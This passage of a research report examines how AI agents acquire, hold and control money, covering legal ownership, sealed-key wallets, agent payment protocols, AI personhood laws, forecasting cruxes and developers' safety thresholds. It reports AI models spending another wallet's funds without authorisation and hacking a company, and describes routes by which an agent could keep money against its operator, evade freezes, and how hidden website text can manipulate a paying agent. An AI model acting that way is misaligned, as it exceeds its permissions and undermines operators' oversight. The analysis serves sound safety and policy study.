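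In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case with a clearer motive. Ishtiaque (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol AI Model Spent Unauthorized ETH to Deploy Smart Contract*, reported that an internal research model had used cryptocurrency from somebody else's wallet to finish putting a program on a blockchain. The currency came from a test network, where developers use coins with no market value, according to Jones (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet’s Sepolia Test Funds*. Ishtiaque's headline omits this detail, which makes the case sound like ordinary theft. The wallet's owner had also left its recovery phrases, which give control of the wallet, in public view.

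The model took test coins from another person's wallet because it had run out of what it needed for its task. This is a small example of what instrumental convergence predicts, but it isn't evidence of an ability to gather wealth, because the coins were worthless and the wallet was unprotected. We also don't know whether the model would have done the same with real money, since it may have treated test coins as common property.

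A test that measures profit would not have revealed either incident. A developer would notice them only by checking what its agents did. This is a reason to record unauthorised acquisition separately from profit, however small the amount.

The largest theft of 2026 differs from these cases because people carried it out, with some use of AI. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November. The sum is almost 150 times the highest value quoted for Truth Terminal's wallet. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the hackers spent months preparing, which included holding sham job interviews and hijacking one of Binance's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element of the attack and that the other steps needed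 no AI.

People planned the Binance theft, so it is evidence of what human criminals can do when a company gives an AI tool too much access. It also shows how much money a patient attacker can reach through one badly protected company. An agent attempting the same theft for itself would have had to keep up the deception for months without its operator noticing.

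## Who legally holds and controls an agent's money

Legal title is ownership that a court will recognise, while custody is practical control. People usually have both over their own savings, but the hackers who robbed Binance in October 2026 gained custody of billions of dollars without legal title. An AI agent can also have custody but not title, because current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services that can't own anything, as *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) explains.

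An agent's earnings therefore belong to someone else, normally its operator. As the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), an agent can't sue a customer who refuses to pay, and its owner can take everything it earns, even after promising it a share.

In a dispute, banks and courts will help the legal owner of the money, but whoever has custody of it controls what happens to it before they get involved. Custody may be all that matters if an agent can spend the money within seconds.

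### Accounts, companies and wallets

An agent can most simply direct money through its operator's account or card, as Luna did at Andon Market. The operator is still the bank's customer and can set a limit or cancel the card. The company that runs a website where the agent tries to shop may also limit what the agent can do there. *Delegation Rights* (2026) treats permission to let an agent use an account as separate from owning the account, because the company controls how people use its website.

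A company offers more independence. It can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name, but someone has to make its decisions. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that software could do this with no human owner behind it. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American type of company whose owners are called members:

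1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a piece of software decides.
3. The person transfers the software and some money to the company.
4. The person resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The company would then legally own the money, and the software would control the company. Bayern (2019) called the result legal personhood "or at least a very close surrogate of it" in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), he said regulators would find it very hard to prevent such companies because founders can choose among many jurisdictions and many ways of setting them up.

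Some critics argued that courts would find a way to stop this. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern answered several versions of that objection, including the claims that his reading of the statutes strays too far from legal experience and that judges would fear a robot takeover. *Algorithmic Entities* (2021) treats the combination of an algorithm and a legal entity as a threat. It covers ordinary corporations and partnerships as well as LLCs, so closing Bayern's route might not be enough.

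A more practical weakness is that a company on paper still needs somewhere to keep its money, and a bank will ask which people own or control it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) points out that governments can also dissolve the companies they create. Dissolving a company ends its legal claim to the money, but software that holds the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet can still move the coins.

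In a trust, a person or company acts as trustee, holding legal title to the money and using it as the trust's terms require. Those terms could include considering an agent's requests. The foundation that looks after Truth Terminal's wallet has a similar role.

Two proposals from 2026 would create new kinds of company for agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "A-corp" that AI systems run but humans own. According to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), its founders would have to disclose the owners and publicly record any changes, so anyone the company harmed would know who owned it. In June, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, offered AI systems a "non-human corporation" in which human shareholders are optional, according to *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (Pearson, 2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected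 that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy would presumably do anything to avoid it.

A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't need a company. Anyone who has its private key, a long secret number, can move the coins. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that blockchains don't require identification, so an agent can create its own wallet and start trading immediately.

Many agents don't hold the keys to their wallets. Services such as Turnkey keep the keys in secure hardware, where the agent's software can't read them, according to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026). The agent requests a payment, and the service signs it only if it meets the operator's rules, such as a maximum amount or a list of approved recipients. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that use the same kind of hardware to create and seal their own keys, so that even the people who deployed the agents can't extract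 the keys.

An agent with sealed keys comes closest to being able to keep money against its operator's wishes. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet makes an agent automated but not independent, because the operator can still shut down the servers it runs on. The operator might then lose the money, since nobody else would have the key.

### What can stop or reverse a payment

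| Route | Legal owner | Who can move the money | What can stop or undo a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's account or card | Operator | Operator and agent | Spending limit, bank freeze, chargeback |
| Company that an agent runs | Company | Whoever the bank accepts, or whoever has the keys | The same, plus a court order or dissolution |
| Wallet with a signing service | Usually the operator | Agent, within the operator's rules | The service's limits, a freeze by the coin's issuer |
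| Wallet whose keys only the agent has | Usually the operator, or a victim if the agent stole the money | Agent alone | A freeze by the coin's issuer |

On every route, whoever runs the agent's computers can also switch it off.

Identity checks come before any payment. Anti-money-laundering rules assume that a human holds each account, and *SoK* (2026), a review of security in agent commerce, concludes that the platform hosting agents' wallets has to carry out the checks. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a version called Know Your Agent, in which a financial company would record who operates an agent, which legal person is responsible for it, how much it may spend and how to withdraw its authority. This would help with agents whose operators cooperate, but an agent acting against its operator would have no reason to register and would probably pretend to be a human customer.

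Card payments are the easiest to reverse. A customer who never receives the goods can ask their bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller. An agent that cheats its customers can therefore lose its income weeks after it arrives. But chargeback rules are designed for a person placing one clear order. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* says that once agents make thousands of payments an hour and pay other agents in turn, there is no settled way to reverse one that went wrong.

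Blockchain payments have no chargebacks, so a buyer normally gets money back only if the recipient returns it. Some merchants use escrow, in which a program holds the payment until the sale goes through. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reports that one escrow system refunded 70 of about 168,000 payments in August 2026, and presents this as a sign that buyers were content. But those payments averaged about $40, which suggests that the buyers were people, so the refund rate is weak evidence about disputes between agents.

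A freeze is the strongest remedy on a blockchain, but whether it is possible depends on which coin the agent holds. Agents mostly use stablecoins, which aim to stay worth one dollar. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis by the blockchain investigators TRM Labs, found that 99.6% of the money in the most widely used agent payment system was in a single stablecoin, USDC. Its issuer, Circle, can block any address from sending or receiving it. An agent that saves in USDC depends on one American company much as a depositor depends on a bank. It could switch to bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it, but it would have to switch before Circle acted and then accept bitcoin's changes in price.

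### Payment systems built for agents

In 2025 and 2026, technology and payment companies launched several systems that let agents pay. They differ most in how they record a human's permission:

- x402, which Coinbase and Cloudflare developed, went live in May 2025. An agent asks a server for something, and the server replies with a price. The agent sends a signed payment, and a company called a facilitator checks it and puts it on a blockchain. The signature proves that the payer had the key, but nothing in the process records a person's approval.
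- Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed instructions that set out what an agent may do, on what conditions and within what limits. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, in April 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*.
- The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, connects AI assistants to shops. The user completes the purchase during the conversation, so permission comes at the moment of sale.
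- The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, launched in March 2026. It lets software pay other software in stablecoins or ordinary money.
- Visa's schemes extend the authorisation and fraud checks that cards already have to purchases that an agent starts. Mastercard is building a system too, Adebayo (2026), in *AI agents are learning to spend money. Who will handle the payments?*, reported.

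Asking a person to approve every payment is impractical when the payments are tiny. CryptoSlate put the cost of one confirmation at 3 to 10 cents, or 4 to 14 seconds of attention from someone whose time is worth $25 an hour. Many things agents buy, such as a one-cent request for data, cost less than that.

A mandate avoids this by giving permission in advance, but it can't guarantee that the agent buys what the person wanted. Splunk's *The Agent Economy* warns that an attacker can manipulate the agent's decision before it pays. For example, if a mandate allows up to $100 for headphones and hidden text on a website leads the agent to buy a worthless pair for $99, every signature would still be valid.

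These systems mainly protect people who let agents spend their money. They protect much less against an agent that spends its earnings from its own wallet, since it could use x402 without a mandate from anyone.

### How much agents really spend

Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported that the analysis company Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million payments on the blockchain Base. But Bitquery found that one wallet on Base had made 13.2 million payments to the same address in 52 days, at about seven-tenths of a cent each. A single program can therefore add millions to a payment count.

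Some of the traffic is people paying themselves, perhaps to make a project look popular. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that a filter built by the data company Artemis classed 64% of x402 transactions between November 2025 and February 2026 as gamed, and 90% on the worst day. Estimates that remove such traffic are much smaller:

| Source | Period | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
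| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026 | x402, without identified tests and self-dealing | $15.0 million |
| Visa | First few weeks from mid-March 2026 | MPP, without identified tests and self-dealing | $25,000 |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | All x402 payments found | $52.7 million |
| Hodge | Same | After removing self-payments, bulk payments and sellers with fewer than ten buyers | $25.6 million |
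| Hodge | Same | The part that looks like AI agents | $0.15 million to $1.9 million |

The range in the last row is wide because a blockchain doesn't record whether a payer is an AI agent or a simple script. For the upper figure, Hodge counted payers that sent varying amounts averaging less than a dollar. The lower figure includes only those that did so for months and either appeared in a public register of agents or paid more than one seller. Both tests would miss an agent that kept buying one service at a fixed price, so the true figure could be higher.

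Hodge put agents' spending at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits the stricter test. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents used about $2,800 of computing in three days, so even $11,000 would have kept them running for less than two weeks.

Most sellers on these systems earn very little. Bitquery found that the median address receiving payments on Base collected $2.50 in August 2026, and that most of July's occasional sellers received nothing that month. Nearly all of the busiest sellers received payments again, so a few steady businesses may exist. But these figures contain no evidence that agents are building up savings, and most of what they spend presumably comes from their operators.

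Small payments could still make an agent harder to notice. Hodge points out that they fall below nearly every value threshold that triggers a check but are so numerous that they exceed nearly every volume threshold. A monitoring system designed for people could therefore miss them or raise far too many alarms.

### Laws against AI ownership

Several American states have acted to prevent AI systems from ever owning anything. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, and that legislators have introduced such bills in 12 states since 2022. Tennessee's governor signed its law in April 2026. In March, Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill 94 to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

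Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* describes one motive for refusing personhood, the concern that companies could escape liability by blaming an AI system that counted as a separate person. Refusing personhood means that a human or company has to answer for the harm, but it doesn't settle which one. Visa notes that the candidates include the person who gave the agent its task, the platform that ran it, the company that built the model and the merchant.

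AI Frontiers expects the bans to have little immediate effect because AI systems have no such rights to lose, but the bans do stop judges from granting any. They don't address whether software can run a company, so they leave room for arrangements like Bayern's. A Missouri bill would go further by barring AI systems from serving as a company's officers, directors or managers and from holding title to any property, including digital assets (Didonna, 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*).

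Even the Missouri bill addresses only who legally owns the money, not who controls it. A court could declare that an agent doesn't own the coins in its wallet, but someone would still have to get the wallet's key or persuade the issuer to freeze the coins.

### Whether property rights would make AI safer

Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, think the law should let advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, because these rights would give the systems a reason not to attack humans. Their argument assumes only that the systems pursue goals and respond to incentives, not that they are conscious.

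They start with a game in which humans and an AI system want different things. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. If humans leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking instead of 3,000, and if they attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too instead of nothing. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

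A treaty wouldn't solve this, because no court would be left to punish a side that broke it and won. But a court can enforce small contracts, such as a sale of computing power in return for a new vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 deals each has gained slightly more than the 5,000 it could have got from a successful surprise attack. Peace is then the better choice if each side expects the other to keep trading, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

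The result depends heavily on how long trade lasts. Enough discounting, which means valuing later gains less, can make the total too small however many deals there are. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out and say that including it would generally just require more deals. If each deal has a probability p of being the last, the expected total is 3 ÷ p, which exceeds 5,000 only when p is below 0.06%. At one deal a day, that is about a 20% chance each year that trade ends. An AI system that thought lawmakers were more likely than that to repeal its rights would still gain more by attacking, unless the deals were worth more or came more often.

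Trade also has to remain worthwhile for the AI. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI better than humans at everything might still hire people to maintain data centres, because its own time would be worth more elsewhere. They accept that this fails if the energy people need to live is worth more to the AI than their work. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that an AI that owned property would have a reason to keep the peace even if it didn't need human labour. It would want to preserve property law, because a precedent for taking humans' possessions could later threaten its own.

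One objection to giving AI systems property rights is that a hostile system could defeat humans by using its income to buy computing power, weapons or political influence. A bank account in its own name would remove many of the obstacles that agents face today. Salib and Goldstein call this a serious concern. They say rights add to the danger when a system that would otherwise face heavy losses in a fight with humans uses its wealth to become so powerful that it no longer fears them or needs to trade with them.

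Salib and Goldstein answer that without rights such a system would attack anyway, so at worst the rights delay the conflict. Their argument depends heavily on this assumption, because if operators could keep a system under control by holding its money and computers, giving it property would weaken that control without preventing any war. They reply that a system needing only money to become dangerous could probably get it without rights, through persuasion or by copying itself across the internet. The agents of 2026 have not shown that they can do this reliably, though future ones might.

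Under their proposal, AI systems would have no general right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities, and the law could forbid them to buy weapons or political influence. A system that broke these rules could lose its property.

Several opponents of AI rights, including Harari, Suleyman and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, worry that rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon think the law could grant rights and still allow a shutdown. A government can dissolve a corporate owner, and the law could allow a reversible pause even for an AI system with a right to go on existing, much as it allows quarantine for people.

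Fines are less certain to work. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, argues that the threat of losing money restrains an agent only if it has a lasting identity, values money highly and faces a legal system that can take its assets. An agent that could copy itself and move its coins to a wallet nobody had linked to it would have no lasting identity, and the legal system could not take its assets.

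## Forecasters' and AI developers' use of resource-acquisition milestones

An agent that could copy itself and hide its money from the courts would be very hard to stop. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who were worried about AI risk, and people who weren't, how much discovering such an agent would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the answers in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

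Twenty-two people took part over eight weeks. The concerned group had eleven members, who were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and two domain experts, and their median estimate was 0.1%. By the end, the concerned group's median had fallen only to 20% and the sceptical group's had risen only to 0.12%, although each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

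The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years as a catastrophe, so a takeover that left most people alive would not count. One concerned participant lowered an estimate from 65% to 55% because they had come to think that kind of takeover was more likely.

### How the study scored a milestone

The researchers looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change someone's estimate of the risk. From about 250 ideas, they chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour. For one of the four, participants predicted whether ARC Evals (now METR) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources effectively and avoid deactivation "in the wild".

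A crux scores well if its answer is uncertain and would move the estimate a long way. If someone's estimate of the risk is p and would become q after learning the answer, the size of the change is:

q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

The researchers calculated this for a yes and for a no, then averaged the two, weighting each by how likely the person thought that answer was. They compared the average with the value of knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of a yes at 35%. A yes would raise her risk estimate to 28%, and a no would lower it to 15.7%. Learning the answer to the crux is worth about 2% as much to her as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

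The median answers to the METR question were:

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an evaluator finds all three abilities by the end of 2030 | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if one does | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if none does | 22.78% | 0.10% |

Each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, so a column doesn't describe any one person. A yes would raise the sceptics' median tenfold but leave the concerned group's median at 25%. Some of the concerned group thought a yes would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others found it slightly reassuring, because it would mean evaluators had noticed the danger in time.

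The median concerned participant expected the answer to this question to be 1.35% as informative as certainty, and the median sceptic expected 0.9%. By the same measure, the hypothetical earnings test, which 90% of dangerous systems and 30% of harmless ones passed, would be about 19% as informative. This gap exists partly because the forecasters were predicting events up to 2100, but they clearly expected a single milestone to be much less informative than that example assumes.

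Even so, no other question did more to bring the groups together. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In a typical pair, the estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would have widened the gap to about 30 points and a no would have narrowed it to about 19, so most of the agreement would come from years passing without a discovery. On average, the pair expected the answer to remove about 5% of their disagreement.

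One sceptic doubted that even a yes would mean much, because a model might have all three abilities "only barely", might never use them outside a test, and might prompt people to improve their defences. Questions about the wider economy were even less useful. The question of whether American economic growth would average 4% a year until 2030 had no value for the median member of either group, partly because 4% growth is not very unusual and has many possible causes.

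### What has happened since 2023

The question stays open until the end of 2030. No evaluator appears to have reported all three abilities in a single model, and there is more evidence for some than for others.

Self-copying looks like the easiest milestone. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that models had copied themselves, but the researchers had directly told them to do so. They contrasted this with scenarios in which an AI must first acquire its own resources. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) put GPT-5 well short of full autonomous replication. GPT-5 could complete half of software tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours, while full replication was estimated to require tasks lasting weeks. Models have improved a lot since then, so that comparison is out of date.

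Whether models can "effectively acquire resources" depends on which results count. The agents in MMM-Bench lost money, but other agents stole millions of dollars in simulation. The study let evaluators decide what counted as effective and accepted tests that closely simulate real conditions. One evaluator could therefore count simulated theft as success while another required money from real customers. The wording also does not specify whether a copy on a rented server would be enough or whether the model would have to break into a guarded data centre.

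A second question in the study asked about an alarming event that could still leave the answer unclear. Participants estimated the chance that by 2030 a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own AI systems, one that had cost at least $10 million, after the system had sought power. Seeking power included hacking and opening or taking control of a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet. The median estimate was 30% in the concerned group and 5% among the sceptics.

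In July 2026, OpenAI models hacked another company on their own (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…*, 2026). The following month, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Hacking is on the study's list, but pausing a planned training run is not clearly the same as disabling the system that did the hacking, so a strict judge would probably want more evidence before answering yes.

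### Forecasts about an AI earning money

Forecasters have also estimated AI's chances of passing Suleyman's million-dollar test. On the forecasting website Metaculus, Spirit59's *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* has a deadline of the start of 2030. In October 2024, the 57 people who had answered put the chance at 13%. A very small prediction market, *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, stood at 15% in April 2025. Both forecasts came before the real-money trials of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what forecasters would say now.

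The two questions also differ in what the AI has to achieve. "Make $1 million" could mean sales of $1 million, a final balance of $1 million or a profit of $1 million. A shop with a 5% profit margin would earn only $50,000 on $1 million in sales. The prediction market avoids this ambiguity by specifying net income.

Loosely worded milestones are easy to declare met. The newsletter *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* says the test "is already being passed". The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* reported that Suleyman also predicted in 2023 that AI would create and sell products autonomously within two years. By the end of 2025, an agent in Anthropic's office was designing T-shirts and selling them at a decent profit. His prediction came true if "autonomously" allows for all the help the agent got from Anthropic and Andon Labs, but otherwise it probably didn't.

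### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers face a similar problem when they decide which abilities should make them add protections or stop work. They publish these decisions in safety frameworks. The role of resource acquisition in these frameworks has changed.

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, treated autonomous replication and adaptation as a threshold at which a model would need stricter protections. In October 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which would lead to more testing and faster preparation but would not trigger the protections automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and it later decided that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require the stricter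 protections.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version lists thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research and misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. None of these mentions earning money or self-replication. The threshold for misaligned systems comes closest. It covers systems that could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to systems that AI companies use heavily internally, because those systems could interfere with the training of their successors. This fits the objection that a dangerous system might never need to leave the company or sell anything.

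The change makes the policy harder for outsiders to check. They can see whether an agent earned money and rented a server, but an argument that a model won't commit sabotage depends mostly on evidence that the developer holds. Anthropic now publishes such arguments in Risk Reports, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomed these but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

OpenAI made a comparable change in April 2025. It split a tracked category, Model Autonomy, into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation. Only self-improvement stayed among the "Tracked Categories", which have thresholds and required safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that self-improvement presents a distinct and possibly irreversible risk, while OpenAI's account of how the other two would cause harm was not yet mature enough. Replication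 became a "Research Category", which OpenAI studies and may later make a Tracked Category.

The definition of that category includes acquiring resources "to maintain and scale its own operations". But it leaves out harm that relies on abilities OpenAI already tracks, so an agent that got its money by hacking would come under cybersecurity instead, where a threshold could apply. OpenAI has no threshold for an agent that earns its money. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An agent with $1 million would have less than a hundred-thousandth of that sum.

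OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, comes closer to describing the ability that matters for takeover. It sorts loss-of-control risks into three tiers, and one example of a top-tier model is one that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". Running a profitable shop would not meet that description, because nobody is trying to stop the shop. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, apart from the parts about self-improvement. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek.

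Google DeepMind calls the same ability "self-proliferation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that the company has used the idea in evaluating its models, and lists resource acquisition as a key part of all three companies' versions. Testing for an ability commits a company to less than setting a threshold does, because the company can publish a score without promising to act on it.

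### Writing a question that a judge can settle

If someone predicts that an AI will make a million dollars by itself, two honest people could look at the same agent and disagree about whether it has done so. The following rules are one way to prevent that, though other rules would also be reasonable.

| Detail | Rule |
|---|---|
| Starting capital | At most $100,000, recorded on the first day |
| Human help | People may open accounts, sign documents and do physical work. They may not choose products, pick among the agent's drafts or correct its mistakes |
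| Custody | The agent can make any lawful payment without approval. The operator may stop the attempt, but this ends it |
| Computing costs | The judge deducts all computing at public prices, including the cost of helper agents |
| Gifts | Donations don't count, and neither do sales to the operator, its staff or its investors |
| Price swings | Only dollars in the account on the last day count. The agent has to sell anything else first |
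| Time limit | 180 days, ending by 31 December 2029 |
| Judge | An accountant whom both sides accept beforehand, with access to the accounts and the agent's logs |

The agent passes if it makes a profit of at least $1 million, where:

profit = final cash − starting capital − later contributions − gifts − unpaid computing − free labour

For example, an agent might start with $100,000 and finish with $1.3 million. Along the way, fans gave it $150,000, and its operator provided $60,000 of computing and $40,000 of labour for free. Subtracting the starting money, gifts and free support leaves a profit of $950,000, so the agent fails by $50,000, although a headline could accurately report that it has more than $1 million.

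The milestone also needs a rule to account for luck, because an agent could reach the target with one reckless bet. The operator could register every attempt in advance and require the same agent to succeed twice in a row. An agent with a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding by luck would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so twice in a row.

Truth Terminal and the MMM-Bench businesses give different answers under the loose wording but the same answer under the strict rules:

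| | Truth Terminal | MMM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Loose wording | Yes, its wallet was worth millions | No, all fifteen businesses lost money |
| Starting capital | Met, with $50,000 in bitcoin | Met, with $1,000 for each business |
| Human help | Failed, because Ayrey chose among its drafts | Mostly met, though people may have done more than the rules allow |
| Custody | Failed, because Ayrey and then a foundation controlled the wallet | Probably met, because the agents could spend from an account and card |
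| Computing costs | Other people paid | The published losses leave them out |
| Gifts | Failed, because strangers donated nearly everything | Met, because customers bought products |
| Price swings | Failed, because the millions were quoted prices | Met, because the money was in dollars |
| Strict rules | No | No |

Under the loose wording, Truth Terminal, a 2024 chatbot, ranks above the leading models of late 2026 that were tested in MMM-Bench. Both fail under the strict rules. Truth Terminal had enough money but broke most of the conditions. The MMM-Bench agents made no money, although they kept to most of the conditions.

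The MMM-Bench result is also weak evidence about the million-dollar question, because no ordinary business could turn $1,000 into $1 million in 77 hours, which requires doubling the money about every eight hours. Under the scoring method of Rosenberg and colleagues, a question has little value when everyone already expects the answer to be no. A lower target, such as covering all their own costs, including computing, for 90 days, would suit the agents of 2026 better, because forecasters could disagree about it and would learn something from either answer.

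Even if an agent met the strict rules, that would not show it could keep its money, because the operator can end the attempt at any time. To test whether it could, a second team could spend 30 days trying to freeze or recover the money. If the agent still controlled half of it afterward, it would have shown an ability close to the one in OpenAI's top tier. The first test should not use real accounts with an agent that might keep the money, so researchers would have to build realistic copies of a bank, a cryptocurrency exchange and a cloud provider.
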